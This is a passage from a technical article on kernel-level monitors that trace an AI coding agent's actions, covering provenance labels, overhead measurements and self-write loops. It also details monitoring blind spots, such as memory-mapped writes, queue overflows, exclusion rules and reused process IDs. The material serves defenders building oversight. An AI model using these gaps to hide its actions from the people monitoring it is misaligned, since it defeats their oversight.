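3. `crontab` writes the scheduler's list. AgentLoupe stores 31 with the file's inode, which is the kernel's internal record of a file.
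4. The scheduler opens the list and receives 31 from it.
5. At two in the morning, the scheduler starts the shell that runs `rm`. Both processes inherit 31, and the deletion enters the trace with that number.

Network connections pass labels on in a similar way. A labelled process marks the socket, the kernel's endpoint for a connection, and a process that receives data through a marked socket takes on the socket's label.

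An operator who finds test output missing could look up number 31 and read the conversation that led to the job. Because the label stays with the file, this lookup doesn't need a time window that covers the twelve hours.

A label can cover more than one exchange with the model. In one of the researchers' case studies, a single labelled chain contains five. Label 31 might therefore cover the user's request and several replies to it, and the operator would still have to find the reply that contains the `crontab` command.

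Bao and colleagues set up two test cases, a delayed job and a file written in one session that affected a later one. AgentLoupe linked the later actions to the earlier interaction in both. The researchers argue from AgentSight's design that it would have failed in both cases, which seems right given its process filter and short window. They leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

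### Too many labels and too few

A system that passes labels on by contact can link an event to an interaction that did not cause it (over-labelling) or miss a link that should exist (under-labelling).

Over-labelling can happen through the scheduler. Once the scheduler has opened the agent's list, it carries the label 31, and by the inheritance rule so would every other job it starts, including a colleague's nightly backup. If the operator opens `invoice.py` in an editor the next morning, the editor also receives 31 from the file, and anything the operator then saves would appear to come from the agent. The label could spread from there to much of the machine, a problem that researchers call dependency explosion.

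AgentLoupe limits this in several ways. A new prompt starts a new label, which the monitor cross-references to the old one without merging the two. An older label cannot replace a newer one, and a label from one session cannot take over a process that belongs to another session. AgentLoupe still records the transfers it blocks, so an investigator can follow them. Users can also make labels expire after a set time, and they can exclude certain files and programs.

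These limits can cause under-labelling. If labels expired after eight hours, the nightly job would lose its link to the agent almost four hours before it first ran. Other links fail because nothing that carries a label connects the agent to the action. For example, if the agent's closing message suggests a command and the operator types it into a terminal, the command reaches the machine through a person and the label is not passed on.

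*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor. It marks a process or file as connected to the agent, without recording which model interaction was responsible. When a marked process exits, it passes its mark to its parent, even if the parent never uses its output. The researchers chose this rule to keep track of short-lived helper processes and accept that it creates some false links.

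Agent-Warden passes a label from a file to a process only after the process has successfully read data from the file, whereas AgentLoupe passes it when the process opens the file. Agent-Warden's stricter rule avoids labelling a program that opens a file and reads nothing. In both systems, renaming a file should not remove its label, because the label is attached to the inode, not the name.

Agent-Warden's marks on files last only as long as the kernel keeps a file's inode in memory. The kernel may drop an inode when memory runs short, and a restart clears all the marks. A restart at midnight would therefore break the link between the agent and the two o'clock deletion.

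Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes either kind of error, and that dependency explosion remains a risk. Their description of the links as definitive is therefore hard to accept. A label reliably records that a chain of contacts led from an interaction to an event, but the interaction may not have influenced the event.

### The cost in running time

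Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks: getting to know a repository (a project's collection of files), writing code and compiling a repository. They ran each task three times with AgentSight running and three times without it. With it, the average time rose from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds for the first task, from 22.54 to 23.64 for the second and from 92.40 to 92.72 for the third.

Bao and colleagues used three similar tasks on another machine, with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs each. They timed the tasks under AgentSight, AgentLoupe with its travelling labels turned off, and the full AgentLoupe. The table gives the increase in completion time over runs with no monitor.

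| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, capture only | AgentLoupe, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% matches the 2.9% average in the first column of the paper's table, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The project's documentation presents the figure as processor load, whereas the table reports elapsed time.

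Labels account for more than half of the time AgentLoupe adds to every task. Compiling shows this most clearly, because it makes many system calls and needs few replies from the model. Labels added about 1.8 seconds to compiling and almost 5 to each of the other tasks, but compiling took only 23 seconds without a monitor, so labels slowed it by the largest percentage. Bao and colleagues' statement that the overhead of passing labels is smallest for compiling is therefore true in seconds but not as a percentage.

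Small differences in these figures mean little. The −0.1% is a sign of that, since a monitor can't make a compiler faster. An agent may take a different number of steps each time it does a task, and the model's response time also varies. Bühler and colleagues examined this variation with other monitoring tools in twelve comparisons, each with ten monitored runs and ten unmonitored ones. In eight comparisons, the median run was faster with monitoring on. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. They calculated that confirming the observed differences would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Three or five runs are too few to distinguish an overhead of 2.5% from one of 4.9%.

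Tests without a model give steadier results. Cui and colleagues repeated a fixed cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, and measured this over 90 rounds. Agent-Warden's average overhead was between 0.2% and 3.5%, depending on the machine and on how Agent-Warden stored its marks. Such a test isolates the monitor's overhead but doesn't show how much a user would notice in a session spent mostly waiting for a model. On the evidence so far, either kind of monitor slows typical work by a few per cent, and travelling labels add more overhead when a task makes many system calls.

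### Older provenance systems and the missing tests

Systems tracked data from one process or file to the next long before agents existed. A whole-system provenance recorder tracks where data came from by having the kernel note which process wrote a file, which process later read it and what that process wrote in turn. *Agent libOS* (2026) names LPM and CamFlow as examples. Bao and colleagues also mention Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, which control information flow by attaching labels to processes and data, so they can also refuse an action because of the labels involved. *ActPlane* applies that idea to agents by enforcing information-flow rules in the kernel, with an overhead of 1.9% to 8.4%.

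An older provenance system could have traced the two o'clock deletion back through the scheduler's list to `crontab` and the agent's process. The trail would have ended there, with the whole session recorded as a single node. AgentLoupe extends the trail into the conversation by starting its labels at the prompt. Agent-Warden is closer to the older systems because its marks start at the agent's process.

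If the operator controls the program that runs the agent, that program can assign the links itself. *Agent libOS* describes a runtime that records explicit connections from a model call through the tool and the system call to the result. The operator then doesn't have to guess which call came from which reply, but has to trust the runtime's records, and the runtime doesn't try to cover the whole machine. The design also doesn't explain why the agent acted, because a label records only that one thing came into contact with another. For that, the paper refers to AttriGuard, which replays a situation in altered form to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted text that the agent had read.

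There is little independent evidence on any of these methods. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, found no benchmark in its catalogue that evaluates a complete chain. No outside team appears to have published a test of how accurately AgentSight or AgentLoupe links events to interactions. When the AgentLoupe team tested AgentSight, it measured only speed. Cui and colleagues compared their design with AgentSight's published description but did not run AgentSight. Their monitor reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two machines. However, they had designed the scenario and knew what the chain should look like, so the result shows that the monitor is consistent but not that it would link events correctly in ordinary use.

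To test accuracy, experimenters would need to know which reply caused each event in runs on a machine that is also doing unrelated work. They could then count wrong links and missing links separately. In the meantime, an operator can check an individual link by hand. If label 31 connects the deletion to a conversation, that conversation should contain either the `crontab` command or a call to a script that runs it.

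## How a monitor avoids recording its own writes

Some of the events on the machine come from the monitor itself, because adding a line to a trace means writing to a file. In the invoice case, the sidecar watches the shared project directory and also keeps `trace.log` there. None of the nine lines in its trace mentioned `trace.log`, so the sidecar must have left its own writes out. Otherwise the afternoon would have gone like this:

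1. At 14:05:31, the agent saves `rounding.py`.
2. The kernel reports a change in the project directory to the sidecar.
3. The sidecar adds a line about `rounding.py` to `trace.log`.
4. Since `trace.log` is in the same directory, the kernel reports another change.
5. The sidecar adds a line about `trace.log`, which leads back to step 4.

In a self-write loop, the agent may write only one file, but the sidecar keeps adding lines about its own log until somebody stops it or the disk is full.

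Administrators ran into this loop long before there were agents to monitor. In the Linux audit system, the kernel reports chosen system calls to a background program, `auditd`, which writes them to a log. In February 2005, a user on the project's mailing list pointed out that a rule covering every `write` call would also cover `auditd`'s own writes to its log. Grubb (2005), in *audit audtid's syscall?*, replied that this was probably expected and that an administrator could add a rule to prevent it. By that summer, the developers had built an exemption into the kernel because the loop could grow very fast.

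### How fast the loop grows

Let g be the average number of new events that one record causes. One event from the agent produces one record, which causes g events and therefore g more records. Those cause g² more, and the total number of records is S = 1 + g + g² + …. Everything after the first record is the same series multiplied by g, so S = 1 + gS. If g is below 1, this gives S = 1/(1 − g).

A value of g below 1 is possible when most records cause no event. Suppose a monitor records only file creation and starts a new trace file after every hundred records. Then g is 0.01, and 10,000 events from the agent yield about 10,101 records, which is harmless. At g = 0.5, each agent event yields two records, and at g = 0.9 it yields ten.

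At g = 1, the series never ends, but it doesn't speed up either. The sidecar in the five steps above is in this position, with one new line for each line it writes. Above 1, every round is larger than the one before. (A single chain can still die out by chance if some records cause no events, but a busy monitor will soon start one that doesn't.)

In the audit system, g was well above 1. In May, Woodhouse (2005) observed in *audit.44 kernel* that `auditd` generated two more log entries for every entry it read. With g = 2, one entry leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. In June, Grubb (2005) reported in *audit* a rule under which logging a single record caused seven to ten events, each with several records. He called the result a "geometric explosion". Even counting only seven events with one record each, the fifth round alone has 16,807 records.

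Activity other than writes can cause the same loop. AgentSight sends its trace to a second language model for review. If its probes recorded all model traffic on the machine, they would also record the review request, and the next review would include it. Each round would then cost money as well as use disk space. AgentSight's process filter should prevent this.

### Batches once a second

A monitor can hold events in memory and write them together, for example once a second. This limits the loop's speed. Each batch is one write, so the number of new events no longer grows with the number of records.

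Writing changes in one-second batches doesn't stop the monitor from recording its own writes. Suppose the agent finishes at 14:09 and nothing else on the machine is active. The batch that the monitor writes at 14:09:00 changes `trace.log`. By 14:09:01 that change is waiting in memory, so the monitor writes another batch, which changes `trace.log` again. The monitor can write a needless batch every second, or 86,400 a day, while the agent does nothing.

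If each batch opens, changes and closes the file, and the monitor records all three events, the trace grows by 259,200 lines a day. At a hundred bytes a line, that is only about 26 megabytes of disk space, but a reader has to find nine lines about the agent among the extra ones. The monitor's own events could also mislead an alerting rule that uses the time of the latest event to decide whether an agent is still working.

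A slow version of this loop can occur in Amazon S3, a cloud storage service that keeps files in containers called buckets and can log every request made to a bucket. According to *Logging requests with server access logging*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), storing a bucket's logs in that same bucket creates an infinite loop of logs. But S3 collects log records and delivers them in files, usually within a few hours, so AWS expects only a small increase in the storage bill. AWS also warns that the extra logs can make the useful ones harder to find.

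### Keeping the trace outside the watched space

The most direct remedy is to write the trace somewhere the monitor doesn't watch. The sidecar can keep `trace.log` in a directory that only its own container mounts. A watcher on the project directory then gets no events when the trace grows, so it needs no rule for ignoring them. AWS's *Enabling Amazon S3 server access logging* similarly recommends storing a bucket's logs in a separate bucket that has logging turned off.

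Keeping the trace somewhere unwatched becomes harder as the monitor watches more. Kernel probes on the whole machine report writes to every disk. If they also report network connections, sending the trace to another machine doesn't help. Such a monitor has nowhere unwatched on the machine to write its trace, so it has to ignore some of the events it observes.

A sidecar can also watch the wrong place. Linux's fanotify interface can notify a monitor of events on a file, directory, mount or whole filesystem that the monitor has marked. A mount is the point where a filesystem joins the directory tree, and two containers that share a directory normally each have their own mount of it. Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)* lists as a bug that a monitor that has marked a mount gets only the events that pass through that mount. A sidecar that marked its own mount would therefore record its own writes to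 `trace.log` and miss all the agent's edits. Marking the filesystem instead covers both containers.

Even when the separation works, it leaves a gap in the record. With logging off for the log bucket, the S3 access logs don't show who read or deleted the logs stored there. Activity in the sidecar's private directory also goes unrecorded, although the agent's container has no ordinary route into it.

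### Excluding a path

If the trace has to stay in the watched space, the monitor can use an exclusion rule to ignore events it caused. The simplest exclusion rule names a file. The sidecar would receive the event for `trace.log`, compare the name with its rule and drop the event.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting logs, measurements and traces from running software, has a collector that can read the files where Kubernetes saves containers' printed output. By default, the collector also prints the logs it has gathered, so it could read its own output back in, which OpenTelemetry's documentation calls a "log explosion". The default configuration therefore uses a path rule to exclude the collector's own log files. Users who want to include them have to send the collector's output somewhere it doesn't read.

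A path rule can fail when files are renamed. Red Hat's *The collector logs should be excluded in fluent.conf* describes a rule in OpenShift Logging, a log collection product, that excluded files whose names began with `fluentd-`. When Red Hat renamed the component to `collector`, the new log files no longer matched, and the collector began reading its own logs. Red Hat warned of a possible feedback loop and problems with memory and message size, and fixed the rule.

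The sidecar could similarly break its own rule by renaming its log. Many programs rename a log when it gets large, say to `trace.log.1`, and start a new `trace.log`. A rule for `trace.log` alone would not cover late writes to the old file. With fanotify, the monitor can instead put an ignore mask on the file, which lists the activities the kernel should not report. According to the Linux man-pages, fanotify identifies files by inode number, so the mask stays with a file after a rename. The mask would therefore still cover the old log as `trace.log.1`, but it would not cover the new `trace.log` until the monitor marked that file too.

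The operator could cover both files with the pattern `trace.log*`, but that would also exclude any of the agent's files whose names start the same way. Even if the rule excluded only the exact name `trace.log`, the monitor would ignore the event if the agent ran a command to tidy the directory and the command emptied that file.

### Excluding a process

To distinguish its own write to `trace.log` from the agent's, the monitor has to know which process made the write. Linux has two interfaces for file events, fanotify and inotify. Each fanotify event includes the ID of the process that caused it, which the monitor can compare with its own ID from the system call `getpid`. Inotify events lack this ID, so a process has no easy way to recognise the events it triggers itself, as Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)* points out.

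Since Linux 5.13, an unprivileged user can set up a limited fanotify listener. According to the Linux man-pages' *fanotify_init(2)*, such a listener gets the process ID only for events it caused itself. An unprivileged sidecar can therefore recognise its own writes, but it can't tell whether the agent or a colleague made the others. It also has to mark files and directories one by one, since it can't mark a whole mount or filesystem.

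The Linux audit system uses process identity too. In May 2005, Woodhouse changed the kernel to stop auditing the process registered as `auditd`. According to *audit system still audits auditd* (2005), the kernel applied this exemption only at the end of a system call. Rules that acted at the start of a call, such as the one Grubb reported, could still produce records about `auditd`. A patch in June added the same check for those rules and for messages from user programs.

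By the formula, an incomplete exemption may not be enough to end the loop. If each record causes seven events and the exemption stops six of them, g falls to 1 and the loop continues. If it stops only five, g is 2 and the loop grows. The sidecar starts at g = 1, so an exemption that stops half of its own events is enough to end the loop, though the sidecar then writes two records per agent event.

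A monitor that exempts only its own process number can still record the writes of its helper processes. In July 2005, a user reported that `auditctl`, the command that manages the audit rules, flooded the console with records when it listed the rules. The user had turned auditing on, but the audit daemon, `auditd`, wasn't running. Knippers (2005), in *auditing auditctl*, replied that the kernel used the process number of `auditd` to decide what to exclude, so without the daemon it had no number to check against. Knippers also saw no reason why the exemption would cover `auditctl` even with the daemon running, since `auditctl` is a separate process. In the invoice case, if the sidecar started `gzip` to compress old traces in the shared directory, `gzip` would have its own process number, and the sidecar would record its writes as someone else's.

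The operator could fix this by excluding every process called `gzip`, but the monitor would then also miss the `gzip` that the agent's `check.sh` runs to compress the test report. The operator could instead exclude the sidecar's container, or the sidecar and all its descendants. This would exclude the helper but not the agent's processes, as long as the agent can't start anything in that container.

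Linux also reuses process numbers. Suppose the sidecar stores its number, 4120, in a kernel filter, then crashes and restarts as process 5377. The filter still contains 4120. If the kernel later assigns 4120 to the agent's `crontab` process, the filter drops the event the operator most wants to see. This problem affects process numbers that a monitor has stored, including those of its helpers. It doesn't affect a direct comparison with `getpid`, because no other process can have the monitor's number while the monitor is running.

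Fanotify can supply a process file descriptor, or pidfd, which refers to one particular process even if its process ID is later reused. But the kernel creates the pidfd only when the monitor reads the event, so if the process has already ended, the monitor receives an error value instead. This could easily happen with a command as short-lived as `crontab`. The safe response is to record the event, since an unnecessary entry does less harm than a missing one.

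A process in a container may have one process ID inside the container and another on the host machine. If the sidecar reads its ID inside its container and passes it to a kernel probe that uses the host's IDs, the probe may exclude an unrelated process instead of the sidecar.

### Marks on open files

Fanotify can also suppress a monitor's own events without comparing names or numbers. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number the process then uses to read and write the file. In its original mode, fanotify includes an open descriptor for the file with each event it reports. The kernel sets an internal flag, `FMODE_NONOTIFY`, on the open file behind that descriptor and creates no fanotify events for access through that descriptor.

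For example, a virus scanner can use fanotify to approve every attempt to open a file. When a program tries to open an invoice, the kernel pauses the program while the scanner reads the invoice and decides. If the scanner opened the invoice in the ordinary way, it would trigger another approval request and then wait for an answer that only it could give. Instead, it reads the invoice through the descriptor that fanotify provides, which triggers no new request.

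This does not help with `trace.log`, because the sidecar opens that file itself, and the kernel treats its descriptor like any other. In principle, the sidecar could open `trace.log` once, receive an event with an unmonitored descriptor, and write all later records through that descriptor. But it would have to request descriptors with write access from fanotify, which would give it write access to every file the agent touched. With such descriptors, reading an event can also fail if the file is a running program.

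Another limit is that fanotify reports file creation and deletion only in a newer mode, which identifies files by a handle and supplies no open descriptor. A monitor using this mode has to open each file itself, which creates events. Most sidecars would need to know about new and deleted files, so few could rely on the flag.

Where the flag does apply, it hides very little: only what the monitor does through that one open file.

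### Tags that show where a record came from

A system can also tag its own activity and skip anything with that tag. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability Supplementary Guidelines* describes this technique for libraries that collect data inside a program. Such a library may report on its own work, such as when it drops a record. If that report goes through the same pipeline, handling it can create another report. The risk applies mainly to events and traces. Metrics are less affected in practice, presumably because another occurrence usually just raises a running total.

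The guidelines suggest either a separate pipeline for the library's own reports or a flag in the context, the small set of values the program passes along with each operation. The library sets the flag when it starts its own work, and any code that finds the flag set records nothing. OpenTelemetry has no standard for this flag yet, so several of its libraries have implemented their own.

Databases that copy changes to one another need something similar, because a change could otherwise travel round a ring of servers indefinitely. MySQL stores the originating server's number with each change, and by default a server skips changes that have its own number. If two servers in a larger ring have the same number by mistake, each discards the other's changes, a problem much like the sidecar's with process number 4120.

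A tag handles helper processes well if it passes to them automatically, but it must not pass to anything else. Suppose a monitor identified its own activity with a label like AgentLoupe's, which spreads by contact, and dropped every event that had it. The label would pass to `trace.log`, and an agent that opened `trace.log` could pick it up. The agent's later actions would then be missing from the trace. Such labels suit attribution much better than exclusion, because an investigator can check a wrong link later but can't recover dropped events.

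### A list of expected writes

A monitor that has only inotify can't compare process numbers, but it knows what it is about to write. It can keep a list of expected writes and compare the file with the list. The comparison uses a hash, a short value computed from some content in such a way that different content almost never gives the same value. For `trace.log`, the method could work as follows:

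1. Before adding a line, the sidecar notes the file's name, the length the file should have afterwards, and the hash of the new line.
2. It adds the line to `trace.log`.
3. The kernel reports that `trace.log` has changed.
4. The sidecar reads the part of the file after the last position it has checked, and compares its length and hash with the list.
5. If they match, it removes the entry from the list and records nothing. If they don't match, it records the change as unexplained.

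The list has to stay in memory or outside the watched directory, because saving it inside the directory would trigger events and start another loop. The sidecar also has to watch only for changes, not reads, because reading the file in step 4 would otherwise trigger an event.

Merged events make step 4 harder. The kernel merges two identical consecutive inotify events if the monitor hasn't read the first. The sidecar may therefore add two lines but receive one event, so it has to check every outstanding entry each time it receives an event. According to the Linux man-pages, this merging means a program can't reliably count file events with inotify. The event for an agent's write to `trace.log` can also merge with the event for the sidecar's write, and the merged event wouldn't show that two processes were involved. The comparison would still find the agent's text because it reads the file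 rather than counting events.

Fanotify may merge events too, but only consecutive events on the same file from the same process. Writes by the sidecar and the agent therefore stay separate, so a rule based on process identity still works.

If the sidecar checked only the new part of the file, it would miss changes to older lines. Hashing the whole file each time would catch them but take more computation as the trace grows. Either way, the sidecar would miss a change that the agent made and reversed before the check, but it would miss much less than if it ignored the file altogether. Other failures, such as when the agent writes to the file between the sidecar's write and its check, usually lead the sidecar to record too much rather than too little.

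### What each rule hides

A monitor checks each event's features, such as its path or process number, against an exclusion rule and drops every event that matches. This can include events the rule's author did not mean to exclude. If a rule matches 10,000 events a day and the monitor caused only 500 of them, the monitor also drops 9,500 events from other sources.

In 2020, a Linux audit user wanted to stop recording a program that ran repeatedly in the background. In *Question about excluding rules*, Steve (2020), an expert on the mailing list, suggested excluding processes with no login identity, but warned that this would also exclude every program that any background service started. If an operator ran an agent's harness as such a service, the same rule could keep all the agent's commands out of the audit log.

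The next table applies the remedies to the four hard cases.

| Remedy | Reused process number | Helper process | Merged events | File that agent and monitor both write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace outside the watched space | no effect | works if the helper also writes outside | no effect | not possible, as the file has to be in the watched space |
| Path | no effect | works if the helper's files match | no effect | hides the agent's writes |
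| Process identity | can hide another process if the monitor stored the number | records the helper unless the rule covers it | works with fanotify, impossible with inotify | separates the writers |
| Mark on the open file | no effect | works if the helper inherits the open file | no effect | separates the writers |
| Origin tag | no effect | works if the tag passes to the helper | can fail if a merged event keeps only one tag | separates the writers if the tag is on the write, not the file |
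| List of expected writes | no effect | works if the helper adds its writes to the list | needs a check of the file, not a count | finds unexpected content but not who wrote it |

A monitor can recognize its own writes by process ID. This is one of the few methods that work when the monitor and the agent write to the same file, but it is also the only one that can fail when the operating system reuses an ID. Excluding writes by file path avoids that problem but can't distinguish the monitor's writes from the agent's in a shared file, which suggests using the two methods together.

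### Requiring both identity and path

The sidecar can drop an event only if its own process caused it and the file is `trace.log`. It therefore still records the agent emptying `trace.log`, which a check on the path alone would miss. If a bug makes the sidecar overwrite `invoice.py`, it records that as well, though it wouldn't if it checked only the process.

The combined rule also makes reused numbers less dangerous. If `crontab` receives the stale number 4120, the filter still lets its events through, because `crontab` writes to the scheduler's list and not to `trace.log`. However, a mistake in either condition brings the loop back. If the sidecar starts a new log under another name, or restarts without updating its number in the filter, its writes no longer match. The resulting flood of records is easier to notice than the events that a broad rule silently drops.

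The rule still misses writes to `trace.log` by any other process that has the sidecar's identity. The operator can check for such writes with a ledger. Each time the sidecar writes a record, it adds one to a count kept in memory or outside the watched space. A separate counter adds one whenever the exclusion rule drops an event. If each write causes one event, the two counts should match.

Suppose that at the end of the day the ledger contains 500 writes, but the rule has dropped 503 events. A helper may have written to the file without adding to the ledger, a crash may have wiped out the last few entries, or another process may have been given one of the sidecar's old process IDs and changed the log. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the sidecar should keep the time, process and size of each dropped event for a while. If the rule runs in the kernel and keeps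 only a total, the operator knows there were three extra events but can't examine them.

A shortage is less alarming but also needs an explanation. If the rule drops only 497 events for 500 writes, the kernel may have merged some events or lost them when its event queue overflowed. Merging can also hide a surplus. If three of the sidecar's events merge with others and the rule also drops three events for writes by other processes, the total is still 500.

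Kernel probes on the `write` system call report each call separately, so they avoid merging. With fanotify, the monitor could count permission events, the approval requests that the virus scanner used, because the kernel never merges them. The monitor would have to reopen `trace.log` for each record and answer its own requests from a separate part of the program, so that it didn't block while waiting for its own approval.

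The operator can also compare sizes. If the ledger's 500 lines are 100 bytes each, `trace.log` should have grown by 50,000 bytes, however many events the kernel merged. If it has grown by 50,300 bytes, something else has added text. A file of the right length may still contain altered lines, which only comparing hashes would reveal.

Some systems aren't precise enough for this kind of check. AWS notes that a customer's usage report may include requests that never appear in the S3 access log, because S3 delivers logs on a best-effort basis and can lose or duplicate a record. A difference of three between the report and the log would therefore mean very little. The sidecar can keep an exact record of its own writes, so the same difference is worth investigating.

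## Events that an outside monitor misses or misorders

The sidecar can keep an exact count of its own writes, but it has no independent count of what the agent did, so its trace can look complete when it isn't. Some events happen where the sidecar can't observe them, and others arrive faster than it can read them. An event's details can change before the sidecar reads them, and routine maintenance can later delete what it recorded.

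### File changes that cause no event

A file watcher can miss changes even inside the directory it watches. According to the Linux man-pages, neither inotify nor fanotify reports changes that a process makes through a memory mapping. A mapping makes a file appear as part of the process's memory, and the process edits the file by changing that memory instead of calling `write`. Some database software edits its files this way. If the invoicing program kept its invoices in such a database, the agent's test runs could alter hundreds of them without the watcher reporting any of the changes.

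Kernel probes on system calls give only partial evidence of writes to a memory-mapped file. They can record the `mmap` call that creates the mapping, so the trace shows that a process could have changed the file, but not whether it did.

Both interfaces also report only what programs on the same machine do. If the agent and the sidecar run on different machines and share a project directory on a file server, the sidecar gets no events for the agent's activity. Inotify also can't monitor `/proc` or `/sys`, where Linux exposes its own state. When it watches a directory, it misses changes made to a file there through a link in another directory.

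Neither inotify nor fanotify automatically extends a directory watch to new subdirectories. If the test runner creates a directory called `results` and immediately writes `summary.txt` in it, the file may already exist by the time the sidecar learns about the directory and adds a watch. The inotify manual suggests scanning a new directory right after adding the watch. The scan finds `summary.txt` if it is still there, but misses any temporary file that the test runner has already deleted. With fanotify, the sidecar can avoid this race by marking the whole mount or filesystem, according to the Linux man-pages.

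### A queue that fills in less than a second

The kernel holds file events in a queue until the monitor reads them. For fanotify, the queue limit was fixed at 16,384 events before Linux 5.13, but administrators can now change it. If the agent's tests cause 50,000 events a second and the sidecar can process 30,000, the queue grows by 20,000 events a second and reaches a limit of 16,384 in about 0.82 seconds. The kernel then discards 20,000 events a second, or 40% of those that arrive.

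If events arrive at a rate of a per second and the monitor processes them at a lower rate p, a queue of size Q fills in Q / (a − p) seconds. The monitor then loses a fraction 1 − p/a of incoming events. A larger queue only delays the start of these losses. For example, suppose a four-second test run causes 50,000 events per second, and a sidecar with a queue of 16,384 events processes 30,000 per second. Of the 200,000 events, the sidecar processes 120,000 during the run and 16,384 from the queue afterwards, so it loses 63,616. A queue of 80,000 would have prevented any loss, but a ten-minute build at the same rates would need room for 12 million events.

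When the queue is full, the kernel discards arriving events regardless of their importance. If the project's `check.sh` set up the nightly job while the tests were still running, the event for the scheduler's list would have about a 40% chance of being discarded.

When a queue overflows, both interfaces add a special event, which shows that events were lost but not which ones or how many. The sidecar should record this overflow event in its trace so that a reader doesn't mistake the gap for a quiet period. A developer could easily leave this out, because the example program in the fanotify manual ignores overflows, as noted in a code comment.

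After an overflow, the sidecar can scan the directory and compare it with the last state it recorded. The scan would show that `settings.toml` had changed, but not how many times, and it would miss any file created and deleted during the gap. Events can also be lost without notice. The fanotify manual lists a bug that prevents the monitor from detecting an error that occurs partway through reading a batch of events.

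### Loss rates in system auditing tests

In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured how many events existing audit tools lose. They configured the tools to log about 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write. They then ran simple workloads whose system calls they could count in advance, so they knew how many records each log should contain. One workload simulated the file activity of a mail server.

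| Tool | Workload | Test machine | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | mail-server simulation, one thread | 2 cores, in a virtual machine | about 66% |
| PROVBPF | mail-server simulation, one thread | 2 cores, in a virtual machine | about 98% |
| `auditd` | mail-server simulation, one thread | 2 cores | none, but the workload ran about 8 times slower |
| sysdig | mail-server simulation | 12 cores | about 60% |
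| Tetragon and Tracee | mail-server simulation | 12 cores | about 90% |
| sysdig | compiling the Linux kernel | 12 cores | almost none |
| eAudit | all seven workloads | 12 cores | none |

The figures for CamFlow and PROVBPF cover only file creation and deletion, because the researchers couldn't match the other calls to log records one by one. To check that speed caused the losses, they inserted pauses into the workload. CamFlow recorded everything once the mail-server simulation ran 16 times slower, while sysdig needed it to run about three times slower. On the larger machine, sysdig lost more than 95% of events in its worst result.

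These rates are probably much higher than normal for an agent's monitor. Several of the workloads make system calls as fast as the machine allows, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Compiling is closer to a coding agent's heaviest work, and sysdig handled it, but Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share of events. Sekar and colleagues add that the designers of those two tools may not have intended them to log every system call. They also tuned eAudit on some of the test workloads, so its perfect score needs an independent check.

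A larger buffer doesn't help much under sustained load. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) gave three tools the largest buffers possible without crashing the system, which were 768 megabytes per processor core for Sysdig and LTTng. In a stress test with 1.6 million events a second on each core, Sysdig still lost 88% of events, LTTng 52% and Linux Audit 99%. Increasing the buffer from 8 to 768 megabytes also reduced the machine's event rate by 35%.

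The 99% loss for Linux Audit seems to contradict Sekar and colleagues, who found no loss with `auditd`. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how records can be lost. The kernel puts each record in a buffer and lets the program continue while background processes empty the buffer. If they fall behind, the buffer overflows. In Sekar and colleagues' single-threaded tests, auditing apparently slowed the programs enough for `auditd` to keep up. The stress test was far more intense, and the systems may also have had different settings.

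### Slowing the agent or losing events

A monitor can avoid overflow with back-pressure, which makes the source of the events wait until there is room for more. Slowed to 30,000 events a second, the four-second test run would take a little over six seconds. With an eightfold slowdown like the one `auditd` caused, it would take 32 seconds, long enough for some tests to time out.

A probe in the kernel can instead filter out events that the operator doesn't need before they reach the queue. In the example, the filter has to remove at least 40% of events to bring the rate down to 30,000. It might drop reads of the code files that the test runner loads each time. Like the exclusion rules for a monitor's own writes, such a filter creates a permanent gap, but the operator knows what is in it, whereas an overflow can drop any event.

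The monitor can also spend less time on each event. Sekar and colleagues estimated that, on their 12-core machine, adding a record to the shared queue took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logging program took 2.9. Doing both for every system call takes 3.7 microseconds, which limits the monitor to about 270,000 calls a second. eAudit instead collects up to 100 records on each core before adding them to the queue as one message, and wakes the logging program after every eight messages. This reduces the average time per call to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds. Its records are also small, at about 17 bytes each in the mail-server simulation, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for `auditd`.

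Batching leaves more events in memory, where a crash would lose them. With twelve cores and the default settings, up to (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 events could be waiting. eAudit limits the risk by sending the most important events, such as process starts, to the logger immediately. Other events wait on their core for at most about 16 milliseconds.

An operator can decide separately for each kind of event whether to slow the agent or risk losing events. The invoice trace contains three process starts and perhaps hundreds of thousands of file reads. The operator could give process starts their own queue and make the agent wait briefly if that queue fills, while accepting that the monitor may lose some file reads during a heavy test run.

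### Details that change before the monitor reads them

A monitor often receives notice of an event first and looks up the details afterwards. Suppose the agent writes a wrong value to `settings.toml` and corrects it half a second later. The sidecar gets the event for the first write, opens the file to save a copy, and finds the corrected version. Its trace then records the corrected content with the time of the first write. The file name that inotify supplies can also be out of date, because the file may have been renamed or deleted by the time the sidecar acts on the event.

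The gap matters more when a monitor approves actions. Linux has a facility called seccomp that filters a process's system calls, and it can refer a call to another process, the supervisor:

1. A process makes a system call, such as `mount`, and gives the address in its memory where the path is stored.
2. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads the path from the process's memory and decides what to do.
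4. It either carries out the action itself or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

If the supervisor lets a system call continue, the kernel reads the path from memory again, and the path may have changed since the supervisor checked it. For this reason, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* tells developers not to use seccomp's user-space notification mechanism for security decisions. It recommends letting a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block an unsafe call.

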